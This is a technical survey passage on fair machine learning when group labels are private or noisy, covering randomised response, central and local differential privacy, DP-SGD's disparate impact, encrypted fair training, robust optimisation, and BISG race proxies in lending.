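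The data gap shrinks because the mechanism mixes the recorded groups more thoroughly, but the true groups still repay at 60% and 40%. If everybody reported at random, the recorded gap would be zero. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh rule out this solution only by requiring the mechanism to use its whole privacy allowance. As the last two rows show, the mechanism that makes the data look fairest also makes it harder to tell whether a classifier is fair.

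With k > 2 groups, there is no formula for the reporting probabilities, so a numerical search is used instead. It looks for the k × k matrix with the smallest data gap, where each entry is the probability that a member of a given true group reports a given label. Here the data gap is the largest relative difference between any recorded group's positive rate and the overall rate. The matrix must satisfy the privacy inequality, make the true label at least as likely as any other, and keep the overall share of wrong labels below a limit ζ. The search requires each true group's size and positive rate, so somebody has to know these before collecting the labels.

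In their experiments, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh set ζ as low as each ε permits. As a result, with a 10% minority, the fewest labels are wrong when the majority reports accurately 82% of the time and the minority reports at random, the reverse of the two-group formula's answer.

### From fairer data to fairer classifiers

A smaller data gap matters only if it leads to a fairer classifier. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove a link for two groups and demographic parity. They consider classifiers that approve the same share of people as have a positive outcome, and among these the ones whose disparity cannot be reduced without losing accuracy. If p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, such a classifier satisfies

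disparity = data gap − (1 − accuracy) / (2p₀p₁).

The lender could reach 95% accuracy by rejecting five of group A's repayers and approving five of group B's defaulters. The approval rates would then be 55% and 45%, a 10-point disparity, which matches the formula (20 − 5/0.5 = 10). At equal accuracy and equal group shares, a smaller data gap therefore means a smaller disparity.

The theorem does not establish that the optimal mechanism makes decisions fairer for the true groups. The formula measures disparity between the groups recorded in the training data after randomisation. The theorem also assumes that the group shares stay the same, but at ε = 1 the mechanism raises the recorded share of a 10% minority to 53%.

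The experiments are better evidence because the main ones used unperturbed test data. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh trained gradient-boosted trees on Adult, with an income threshold of $26,000, and on records of law students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Averaged over 20 random splits, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on true labels. The optimal mechanism reduced the disparities in demographic parity and equal opportunity more than randomised response did, and its advantage grew with ε. It nearly halved both disparities on the law school data and reduced them by at least 2% on Adult. With five or ten groups, it performed about as well as existing mechanisms at small ε and better at large ε.

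The optimal mechanism's advantage over randomised response grows as privacy weakens, so it is unlikely to come from privacy. At ε = 5, randomised response leaves 99% of labels correct, while the optimal mechanism still sets the larger group's labels by coin flip and leaves 75% of all labels correct if the groups are equal in size. It reduces disparity by discarding more information than the privacy guarantee requires.

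A developer could protect the label completely by training without it. None of the experiments includes this baseline. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh reject fully random labels as useless, but in their own results accuracy hardly depends on how noisy the labels are. The noisy labels are worth collecting mainly to enforce or audit fairness.

They tested one such use, replacing randomised response with the optimal mechanism in the two-stage method of Mozannar and colleagues. On the law school data, accuracy was similar and the equalised odds disparity was smaller at most privacy levels. On Adult, the disparity was smaller at large ε, but at small ε the optimal mechanism gave higher accuracy and more disparity. They do not say whether they measured these disparities on true or noisy groups, so the improvements could partly reflect the mixing.

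The same uncertainty affects their comparisons with two established fairness methods at ε = 1. FairProjection, which adjusts a trained model's predictions, left a demographic parity disparity of 26.8 points on COMPAS, compared with 24.3 for the optimal mechanism at the same accuracy of 68.1%. On Adult, the disparities were 11.5 and 11.0 points. These disparities were probably measured between true groups, because at ε = 1 the mechanism reduces the disparity between recorded groups to at most 35% of the true disparity, unless the predictions use the noisy label. A recorded disparity of 24.3 points would then imply a true disparity of at least 69 points, which is implausible.

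FairBalance instead reweights the training data. On German credit records, the optimal mechanism was more accurate than FairBalance (76.3% against 70.4%), and both had an equal opportunity disparity of 19.7 points. However, the optimal mechanism had a larger average difference in true and false positive rates (20.6 points against 17.2). Local noise can therefore leave large disparities. Developers also cannot set a target disparity with it, though they can with FairProjection.

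### A trusted holder needs less noise

If a regulator holds the true labels, it can protect them with far less noise than individuals can. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) describes two methods for a company that has features and outcomes and a regulator that has the group labels. Both protect only the labels, by ensuring that any output stays almost equally likely if one person's group changes and everything else stays the same.

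The simpler method adapts the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues.

1. The company trains a classifier without group labels.
2. The regulator counts the people in each combination of prediction, group and outcome, which makes eight counts for two groups. It adds random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε.
3. Hardt and colleagues' linear programme then runs on the noisy counts, with a slightly looser limit on disparity to allow for the noise.

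Changing one person's group lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the noise only has to hide a total change of two, however many people are in the data. But under local privacy, each additional person adds more noise. The next table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) in the estimated number of group A defaulters the lender approves, at ε = 1.

| Applicants | True number | Error with randomised response | Error with a trusted holder |
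|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 29 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 288 | 3 |

The theoretical guarantees differ even more. With m people, |𝒜| groups and a target disparity of γ, Jagielski and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − β each disparity is at most

γ + 8 ln(4|𝒜|/β) / (qmε − 4 ln(4|𝒜|/β)),

where q is the smaller share of the data among the two group-and-outcome combinations being compared. For the lender at ε = 1, about 2,100 applicants are enough to keep the disparity within 10 points of the target with 95% probability. The corresponding guarantee for Mozannar and colleagues' local method required 360 million. The comparison flatters the trusted holder, because its formula covers only the people in the data and leaves out sampling error. But sampling error alone would not require hundreds of millions of people.

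Post-processing still needs every new applicant's group label, and the result may be less accurate than the best fair classifier. Jagielski and colleagues therefore made a private version of constrained training, which adds noise to the disparities measured in each round and a little randomness to the choice of classifier. It satisfies a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

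Privacy creates a trade-off in this method. Without privacy, the algorithm can run until it is as close to the best fair classifier as the developer likes, but the private version reveals a little about the labels in every round, so more rounds require more noise in each. The developer must also cap the total penalty on disparities at some value B. The bound on extra error grows in proportion to B, while the bound on disparity contains the term 1/B. Raising B from 20 to 100 reduces that term from 5 points to 1 point but makes the bound on extra error five times as large.

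If the classifier may use the group label in decisions, and only false positive rates have to match, B can be as low as the number of groups and the trade-off almost disappears. Jagielski and colleagues show why the label helps with an example in which changing one person's group can shift the lowest achievable error rate by an amount on the order of 1/m when classifiers can use the label, and 1/(γm) when they cannot. Without the label, a stricter fairness target therefore makes one person's group more influential, and hiding that influence takes more noise.

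They tested both methods on records of about 2,000 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. Post-processing achieved good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at meaningful privacy levels. The private version of constrained training did so only when ε was too large to offer useful protection. They argue that 10 times as much data would produce the same trade-off at a meaningful ε. So a company with a small dataset may have to choose between protecting labels and keeping them out of decisions.

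### Small groups lose more under private gradient descent

Most of the evidence that central privacy harms fairness comes from a different technique, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which protects entire records. DP-SGD trains neural networks in small steps. At each step, it calculates how each example would change the model (its gradient), shrinks any gradient above a fixed size (clipping), adds up the results and adds random noise. Clipping limits any one person's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

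Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how private training affects rare examples. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, accuracy was 97% on eights and 99% on twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it was 77% on eights and 98% on twos.

Clipping and noise in DP-SGD both make the rare digit, eight, harder to learn. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a size of 12 for eights and below 3 for common digits, because the model still had more to learn about eights. Clipping every gradient to a size of 1 removes this difference, so eights lose the extra influence that would have helped the model learn them. With clipping alone, accuracy on eights was 93%. A random batch of 256 examples also contains only two or three eights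 and nearly 30 of a typical common digit, so the same noise obscures more of what the eights contribute. Clipping and noise together reduced accuracy on eights much more than clipping alone.

The pattern was similar in more realistic tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify sex from 29,500 images of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a test of tweet sentiment, all models learned the 60,000 tweets in Standard American English almost perfectly, but the private models lost much more accuracy than the ordinary ones on the 1,000 in African-American English. Private training tended to reduce accuracy most on classes where the ordinary model was already weak.

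How much accuracy a group loses under differentially private training depends on more than the group's size. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on wildlife images, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model still recognised them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and 68 points on the underrepresented one. On Adult and a Dutch census dataset, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. The study suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy mechanism and how complex each group's data are.

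Stronger privacy does not always widen the accuracy gap between groups. In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), the gap in training accuracy between women and men grew during private training, and it grew more at weaker privacy levels (ε = 4.98 and ε = 16.2) than at stricter ones. Stricter privacy lowered accuracy for everyone, which left less room for a gap. The paper proposes that the gap grows because, as the model improves on the majority, more minority examples become outliers and have their gradients clipped.

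Several remedies reduce the harm, generally at some cost:

- Group-specific clipping limits allow larger gradients for groups that need them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that such methods help in experiments but guarantee no form of fairness.
- PATE, a method in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final model, had a smaller unequal effect than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels in research that *SoK* describes. The number of voting models matters.
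- Importance sampling draws small groups more often. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that it reduced the accuracy gap at the same ε, but on celebrity photographs it lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points for ε between 2 and 12. It reduced the gap more than group-specific clipping did, and also lost more accuracy.

In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) present a more recent method that generates artificial data instead of training a classifier directly. The method represents both groups equally in every training batch. Members of the smaller group are therefore drawn more often, which puts their privacy at greater risk, so the method sets a separate noise level for each group. A second phase of training removes the connection between group membership and all other features. They report significant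 fairness improvements across several prediction tasks under differential privacy.

The method's output is somewhat less realistic as a result. If one group repays loans more often than another, ideal output would show no difference, so a lender could not use it to measure the real gap. Like group-specific clipping and importance sampling, the method also needs group labels during training, so a developer without them cannot use it.

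### Why privacy rules out guaranteed fairness

A theorem by Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applies to every differentially private algorithm, whereas the unequal losses under DP-SGD might be specific to that algorithm. The theorem shows that an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy at any finite ε and always outputs an approximately fair classifier, whatever the population, can output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer. If the lender approved everyone, it would be right 50% of the time.

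The lender's data illustrate the reasoning when the fairness criterion is demographic parity. Suppose the algorithm has a nonzero probability of outputting the classifier that approves 57 people in group A and 36 in group B. We can change the group labels of 79 people, one at a time, until everyone the classifier approves belongs to A and everyone it rejects belongs to B. Each change can reduce the probability of this classifier by at most a factor of e^ε, so the probability never reaches zero. The algorithm might therefore output the same classifier on the changed data, where the disparity is 100 points, so an algorithm that must never be unfair must never output this classifier. The same argument excludes every classifier that approves some people and rejects others.

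Agarwal extends this to equal opportunity and equalised odds by changing features and outcomes as well. The proof starts with any classifier that rejects someone in one group and approves someone in the other. The next step is to construct a population almost entirely of people like these two, in which nearly all those rejected would have repaid and nearly all those approved would default. A series of small changes turns the original population into this one.

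Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues had published a similar result for exact equality of error rates in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019). Agarwal found a gap in their proof. The proof relies on a classifier having different true positive rates in two groups on a modified population, but both rates are 1. Agarwal's proof avoids this problem and also covers approximate fairness.

The theorem is much less restrictive in practice than it sounds because it assumes that the privacy guarantee is pure (δ = 0), that every output must be fair, however improbable, and that the algorithm must be fair on every conceivable population, however absurd. In the lender's case at ε = 1, 79 changes can reduce the probability of the unfair classifier to about one part in 10³⁴ of its original value, making that failure too rare for any lender to care about.

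Relaxing the second assumption is enough to make useful algorithms possible. The private post-processing method of Jagielski and colleagues satisfies pure differential privacy for the labels, but it guarantees a small disparity only with high probability and when each group has enough people. Cummings and colleagues likewise give an efficient algorithm that is private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability.

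Other results show that the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy depends on the task and the definition of fairness. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) identifies conditions under which perfect fairness and differential privacy are compatible when selecting individuals from a pool. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that, for some populations, no classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity can exceed trivial accuracy, even without privacy. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, even when differential privacy is relaxed to allow a positive δ, accurate private algorithms can have a large accuracy gap between groups. Under very strict privacy the gap can close, but only because accuracy falls.

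### Training on encrypted labels

Encryption removes the need for a trusted holder without adding noise to the labels. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) uses secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, to let a company and a regulator calculate a result from data neither can read.

Each person splits their group label into two random-looking numbers. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, somebody in group 1 might draw the random number 37, send it to the regulator and send 64 to the company. The two add up to 101, which wraps around to 1. Either number alone could belong to a member of any group. The actual system wraps around at 2⁶⁴.

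The company and the regulator can add up hidden labels by each adding their own pieces. Multiplication takes more work, and they prepare for it by generating sets of hidden random numbers in advance, for instance overnight. These operations are enough for three tasks:

- Training: the two parties jointly fit a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. The company sees the features and outcomes and receives the finished model, which stays hidden from the regulator.
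- Certification: they check whether an existing model meets the constraint, and the regulator stores a digital fingerprint of it.
- Verification: if a rejected applicant complains, they check that the company's model matches the fingerprint and gives the same decision.

The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the model's score, as a proxy for the ratio of approval rates. This is practical because the calculation that combines group labels with features is needed only once, before training. Encrypted arithmetic requires whole numbers of limited size and is slow for curved functions, so Kilbertus and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with three straight lines.

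They measured the running time on a laptop for 10 passes through each dataset, not counting the advance preparation.

| Dataset | Training examples | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 1 minute | 0.25 seconds |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 minutes | 0.29 seconds |
| Adult | 16,384 | 43 minutes | 0.80 seconds |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 51 minutes | 0.83 seconds |
| New York police stops | 65,536 | 111 minutes | 0.77 seconds |

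Training took several orders of magnitude longer than on unencrypted data, though this matters little for a lender that retrains its model once a month. Accuracy was within 4 percentage points of an unencrypted fair method on every dataset, however strict the fairness constraint was. The hardest case was COMPAS with seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only 10 positive cases in the training data. As the constraint tightened, the classifier tended to predict a negative outcome for everyone, and did so sooner than the unencrypted method.

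A model can satisfy the certified constraint and still have unequal approval rates. Dividing all of its weights by 10 divides the covariance by 10 but leaves every decision unchanged. One training method that Kilbertus and colleagues tried and rejected satisfied the constraint this way, shrinking the weights while approval rates stayed unequal. A company could do the same on purpose to obtain a certificate, unless the regulator fixed the scale of the weights or checked approval rates directly. The security proof assumes that the two parties follow the protocol and do not pool their pieces.

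Encryption hides the labels during the calculation, but the result can still reveal them. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that consists partly of copies of training examples. If race is among the features, anyone who receives the model can read the race of the people whose examples it contains. A model without such copies can also leak labels, because a company could run the training twice, adding one customer the second time, and work out which group label would explain the change in the weights. Kilbertus and colleagues exclude attacks on the finished model from their guarantee.

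Differential privacy addresses this leak and can be combined with encryption. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a company and a regulator could run differentially private fair training inside an encrypted computation. The labels would then be unreadable during training and hard to infer from the model, and training would need only the low noise of the central approach. Neither technique stops a company from guessing race from features that predict it, such as postcodes.

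### Why local and central privacy point in different directions

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh conclude that local privacy is a beneficial alternative to central privacy, which can harm fairness. But the experiments behind this contrast randomise different things. The local experiments randomise the group label and leave features and outcomes exact, so the model loses mainly the information that would let it treat groups differently. The central experiments use DP-SGD, which limits what the model can learn from every part of a person's record. Small groups suffer under DP-SGD because they have fewer records to average out the noise.

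The experiments also define fairness differently. Studies of local noise compare groups' approval rates or true positive rates, while studies of DP-SGD compare their accuracy, and the gap between groups can shrink on one measure while it grows on the other. If the lender approved everyone, it would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but its decisions would be correct for 60% of group A and only 40% of group B. A technique that makes a model cruder can therefore appear fair in one kind of study and unfair in the other.

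When local and central differential privacy protect only the group label, and the developer uses that label to enforce a fairness constraint, the central form is better because it gives much more precise estimates of each group's true rates at the same ε, especially for small groups. Local noise is useful because people may have nobody they trust with their labels, but encryption makes it less necessary where a company and an independent regulator are willing to run the computation together.

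## Training against the worst case on income and credit data

If errors in group labels may depend on people's features in unknown ways, a developer cannot calculate the true groups' rates from the recorded ones, but can still work out which rates are possible and train a classifier that would be fair under all of them. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods of this kind and tests them with up to half of the group labels wrong. On average, both kept disparities near or below the permitted limit. When many group labels were wrong, though, the classifiers were only slightly more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

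### How far naive training can go wrong

Naive training enforces fairness on the recorded groups as if every label were correct. How unfair the result can be to a true group depends on how much that group differs from the people recorded as its members. Wang and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance:

distance = max over S of |p(S) − q(S)|

Here p and q are the distributions of features and outcomes in the true group and the recorded group, and S is any description a person might fit. If 50% of the true group lives in the north but only 30% of the recorded group does, the distance is at least 0.2.

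The distance limits the damage, as a short proof shows for demographic parity:

1. The classifier decides on the basis of features, so "approved by this classifier" is itself a description that a person may or may not fit.
2. The approval rates of the true group and the recorded group therefore differ by at most the distance.
3. The overall approval rate does not depend on anyone's label. If the recorded group's rate is within the permitted limit of the overall rate, the true group's rate is within that limit plus the distance.

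No smaller bound holds in general, because a classifier might approve exactly the people on whom the two groups differ most. The argument also works for equal opportunity if the developer compares only people with a positive outcome.

Measuring the distance requires true labels, but the label error rate can sometimes bound it. Suppose 100 people belong to group A and a clerk records 100 people as A, with 80 people in both sets. Those 80 contribute equally to both approval rates. Any difference comes from the 20 members the clerk missed and the 20 outsiders the clerk included, so it is at most 20 percentage points. When the true and recorded groups are the same size, the distance is at most the share of true members with a wrong label, whichever people the clerk got wrong. If the classifier also uses the recorded label, the distance equals that share, because in this example 20% of the true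 members are recorded in another group and none of the recorded members are.

When the sizes differ, the bound is the share of true members with a wrong label or the share of recorded members who do not belong, whichever is larger. This affects the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one of which uses the race groups white, Black and other in the Adult income data. These groups make up 85%, 10% and 5% of people, according to *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026). Wang and colleagues moved randomly chosen people to one of the other two groups with equal probability. When they moved 10% of people, about 51% of those recorded as "other" were outsiders, so the safe bound for that group is 0.51, but they used the label error rate of 0.10.

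### Fair to every nearby group

The first method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set. The fairness constraint has to hold for every possible group within a chosen distance of the recorded one. If that distance is large enough to include the true group, a classifier that meets the constraint is fair to the true group.

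The algorithm repeats three steps. It adjusts the classifier to reduce errors and penalised violations, raises the penalty on any constraint that the classifier violates, and shifts weight between training examples towards the group composition under which the classifier looks most unfair. After each shift, it pulls the weights back within the permitted distance.

This protects against some groups that could not exist. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, the clerk mislabels 20 people in each, and the lender approves 10 people from each recorded group. A distance of 0.2 allows group A's true approval rate to be anything from 0% to 30%. But the lender approved only 20 people in total, so the rate cannot exceed 20%.

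### What two separate datasets can reveal

The second method avoids some of this excess by using bounds from *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). They consider an auditor with two datasets. One contains decisions and proxies such as addresses, and the other contains proxies and group labels, as a census does. Neither dataset contains both decisions and group labels.

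In the divided city, such an auditor can work out that at least 50 of the 60 approved northerners belong to group A, because only 10 of the 100 northern applicants belong to group B.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Approved applicants, both groups | 60 | 33 | 93 |
| Approved in group A, at least | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Approved in group A, at most | 60 | 10 | 70 |

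Group A's approval rate is between 50% and 70%, and group B's is between 23% and 43%, so the disparity is between 7 and 47 points in favour of A. In general, if a share g of the people with a given proxy value belong to the group and a share r are approved, the share who are both in the group and approved is at least max(0, g + r − 1) and at most min(g, r). The auditor adds up these limits over all proxy values.

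Kallus and colleagues prove that every disparity in the interval is consistent with both datasets, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot narrow the interval. It shrinks to one number only if the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision for every person. An auditor can also get a single number by assuming that, among people with the same proxy value, decisions are unrelated to group. In the divided city, this assumption gives 21.6 points, which is correct if the lender looks only at addresses. But Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic in most cases, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects group and decision.

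The intervals are often wide because a mixed neighbourhood allows many different splits of approvals between the groups. If the districts were 70% and 30% group A instead of 90% and 10%, the same approvals would be consistent with any gap from 33 points in favour of B to 87 points in favour of A. True positive rates are even harder to bound, because the auditor does not know how many people in each group would repay.

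Two case studies by Kallus and colleagues show how much the choice of proxy matters. In the first, they compared approval rates for white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants in 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the proxy. Every interval of possible disparities contained the true one, which they could check because applicants had reported their race, but each was so wide that it also included zero. A larger sample would hardly have helped, because sampling error was small. Using both proxies was little better than using county alone. Assuming that approved applicants with similar incomes have a similar racial mix narrowed the income-only interval somewhat, enough to suggest that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate.

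The second study examined an algorithm that decides whether patients need a high dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Two genes that affect the right dose are strongly correlated with race, so they make a good proxy for it. With these genes alone, the bounds showed that the algorithm detected a need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. When current medications were added to the proxy, the bounds also showed that it detected this need more often in Black patients than in the rest. Even then, the direct comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear.

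### Soft group assignments

Wang and colleagues turned this audit into a training method that uses the recorded label as the proxy. The developer needs a small dataset with true and recorded labels, but it does not need to include features or outcomes. It might show that 80% of people recorded as A belong to A.

Each person in the main dataset then receives a weight for every true group, which represents the probability of belonging to it. The weights can depend on the recorded label, the outcome and the classifier's prediction. They have to satisfy two conditions:

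- each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1;
- among people recorded as A, the average weight for A is 80%, and likewise for every other combination of recorded and true group.

Within these limits, the weights for A could be high for rejected people and low for approved ones, or the reverse. The classifier must be fair under all permitted weights. The limits rule out the 30% approval rate in the earlier example, because no permitted weights can give more approvals than the lender made.

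The recorded categories can differ from the true ones. For example, a developer could use country of residence as a noisy label for the language a person speaks at home, if the small dataset links the two. However, the guarantee depends on true and recorded labels having the same relationship in the small dataset as in the main one, which might not be the case if the small dataset is a sample of volunteers.

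### The guaranteed algorithm and the practical one

Soft assignments are difficult to train with because the set of weights consistent with the data changes whenever the classifier approves different people. The constraint can therefore be non-convex even where an ordinary fairness constraint would be convex, so a gradual search may get stuck at a poor solution.

Wang and colleagues give one algorithm with a guarantee and use another.

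| | Ideal algorithm | Practical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the classifier | Finds the best classifier for the current penalties | Takes one gradient step |
| Handling the weights | Solves a nested problem over classifier and weights together | Finds the worst weights for the current classifier, then treats them as fixed |
| Result | A random mixture of classifiers | The best single classifier found |
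| Guarantee | Close to the best robust classifier, with small expected violations | None |

The ideal algorithm assumes a procedure that solves a non-convex problem almost perfectly in every round, and there may be no efficient way to do this. Part of its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving that part takes 16 times as many rounds. The practical version trained each model in less than 10 minutes.

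Celis and colleagues criticise both algorithms because the guarantee for the ideal one holds only on average over the random mixture and does not extend to the practical one. Their own corrected constraints have a high-probability guarantee for a single classifier, but only when errors are random and occur at known rates.

### Results on income and credit data

On Adult, where the task was again to predict incomes above $50,000, Wang and colleagues required each race group's true positive rate to be no more than 5 points below the overall rate. The second task was to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, grouped by education into graduate school, university, and high school or other. Each group's true positive rate could be at most 3 points below the overall true positive rate, and its false positive rate at most 3 points above the overall false positive rate.

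In the baselines, the fairness constraints barely changed the error rate when the group labels were correct. On Adult, the error rate was 0.1447 without constraints and 0.1459 with constraints on the true groups. The unconstrained classifier exceeded the fairness limit by 2.3 points, while the constrained one stayed 4.7 points inside it. On the credit data, the error rate was 0.1797 without constraints and 0.1796 with them. The unconstrained classifier exceeded the limit by 2.6 points, and the constrained one stayed about 1 point inside it.

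Naive training became less fair to the true groups as Wang and colleagues raised the share of wrong group labels from 10% to 50%. It still satisfied the fairness constraints on the recorded groups, and its error rate stayed close to that of training with the true group labels. A developer with only the recorded labels would therefore not have detected the unfairness.

The next table shows results for the two robust methods. Each cell gives the error rate, then how far the worst-off true group exceeded the limit, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the group was within the limit.

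| Wrong labels | Adult, distance | Adult, soft assignments | Credit, distance | Credit, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2%, 0.2 | 14.8%, −4.8 | 20.6%, −0.6 | 18.2%, 0.0 |
| 20% | 20.0%, −4.5 | 15.7%, −4.8 | 20.9%, −0.8 | 18.2%, 0.4 |
| 30% | 21.6%, −4.4 | 15.8%, 0.2 | 21.2%, −0.6 | 19.8%, −2.5 |
| 40% | 20.9%, −1.9 | 18.8%, −1.6 | 21.0%, −1.7 | 21.3%, −2.8 |
| 50% | 21.9%, −3.0 | 21.8%, 0.4 | 21.1%, −1.5 | 21.1%, −1.4 |

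A classifier that always predicts "no" is wrong for about 24% of people on Adult and 22% on the credit data. It also satisfies every constraint, because its true and false positive rates are zero in all groups. On Adult with 20% of labels wrong, the distance method lost nearly 60% of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over this trivial one, while soft assignments lost 13%. With 50% wrong, both lost nearly 80%. On the credit data with 10% of labels wrong, the distance method lost more than 60% of the advantage.

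The fairness results are less certain than they appear from the averages. Four of the 20 averages are slightly past the limit, though all four are within one standard error of it. The standard errors over 10 random splits are as large as 3 points, which implies that single runs in those cases varied by about 10 points. Wang and colleagues also report the violation for the group with the largest average, which can be smaller than the largest violation in a typical run. A lender deploys one model, and an average close to the limit is only weak evidence that this model will be close to it too.

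### Why the full guarantee is so strict

The reported classifiers are too accurate to have met the robust constraints exactly. On Adult with 10% of group labels wrong, the distance constraint must hold even if a tenth of the people in a recorded group don't belong to it. In the worst case, those people are all high earners whom the classifier identified, and the true members they displace are all high earners it missed. Only about a quarter of people are high earners, so replacing the wrong members with the true ones could lower the group's true positive rate by about 40 points, and the limit allows 5. At least one recorded group has a true positive rate no higher than the overall rate, so it has no margin to absorb the drop.

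A classifier could pass such a test only by identifying at most 5% of high earners or by identifying all of them, which in practice would mean predicting a high income for a very large number of people. A classifier of the first kind would have an error rate of almost 23%, compared with the reported 15.2%. Soft assignments have the same problem. About half of the people recorded as "other" belong in another group, so the permitted weights include a case in which the classifier identifies no high earners in the true group.

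Wang and colleagues report that both methods met their robust constraints on test data, but the search for the worst case was presumably as approximate in testing as in training. During training, they also replaced the yes-or-no decisions with smoother functions and loosened the constraints to compensate. The experiments therefore test partial protection, which reduces accuracy less than the full guarantee would.

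By the same reasoning, a useful classifier can satisfy the distance constraint for demographic parity only if the distance is smaller than the permitted disparity. A lender that allows a 5-point disparity and has 2% of labels wrong in groups of stable size could satisfy the constraint with a useful classifier. If 20% of labels were wrong, it could satisfy the constraint only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

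### When worst-case protection is worth its price

Robust training suits a developer who has good reason to think that errors are related to decisions, has fairly accurate labels, and considers unequal treatment worse than a less accurate model. It makes little sense for labels that the developer randomised for privacy, because correcting for the known error rate loses less accuracy than guarding against error patterns that cannot occur. In tests with random errors, Celis and colleagues found that their corrected constraints usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than the robust approach. Wang and colleagues also tested only random errors, so their experiments show how much accuracy robust training loses, but not how well it works when errors are related to decisions.

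Before accepting a higher error rate, a developer should find out how unfair the ordinary classifier is. On Adult, the distance method at 20% noise raised the error rate by 5.5 points to correct a violation of 2.3 points. If the small dataset with true labels also contains features and outcomes, the developer can run the classifier on it and measure the disparity directly. The *FairSplit* results suggest that robust training may be unnecessary when the rate of random error is low.

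### Less pessimistic versions

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the excess caution. In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues replace the single constraint for the worst labelling with a separate constraint for every labelling that fits the noise information. There are too many constraints to penalise individually, so a second model learns how heavily to penalise each one from a description of it. If that model is too simple to enforce every constraint, training satisfies only averages of them. This avoids the trivial classifier but gives up protection against the worst case.

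Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, use knowledge of the noise to shrink the set of distributions that a robust method has to guard against. They consider only true distributions that the known noise process would turn into something close to the noisy data, rather than every distribution close to the noisy data. They prove that the resulting decisions are less conservative, and in resource allocation problems the method can also produce more equal allocations. The work concerns decisions under noisy data in general, so its benefit for classifiers with wrong group labels remains to be tested. The method also requires a known noise process, which a developer with a surname or address proxy usually lacks.

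Wu and colleagues extended the distance bound and the first robust method to their ranking measure. The measure compares pairs of people, so an error in either person's group label can put the pair in the wrong category. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, 36% of pairs contain at least one wrong label, and the worst case becomes correspondingly harder to guard against. The later tests on voter turnout and the comparison of 14 classifiers also include robust training. A related approach protects groups for which the developer has no labels.

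## Race inferred from name and address in US lending

US lenders outside the mortgage market usually know a customer's surname and address but not their race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally forbids them to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home mortgages, for which lenders report applicants' race, according to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending. A lender may also ask applicants to volunteer their race if it uses the answers only to check compliance, as *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes.

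Regulators nevertheless expected lenders to use proxies to look for discrimination in their own lending, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Until July 2026, federal credit rules covered both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which means that a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. A lender could justify such a policy by a legitimate business need, but not if an alternative would meet the need with less harm.

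### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard proxy is BISG, which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for health research. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address. For race r, surname s and area g, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s),

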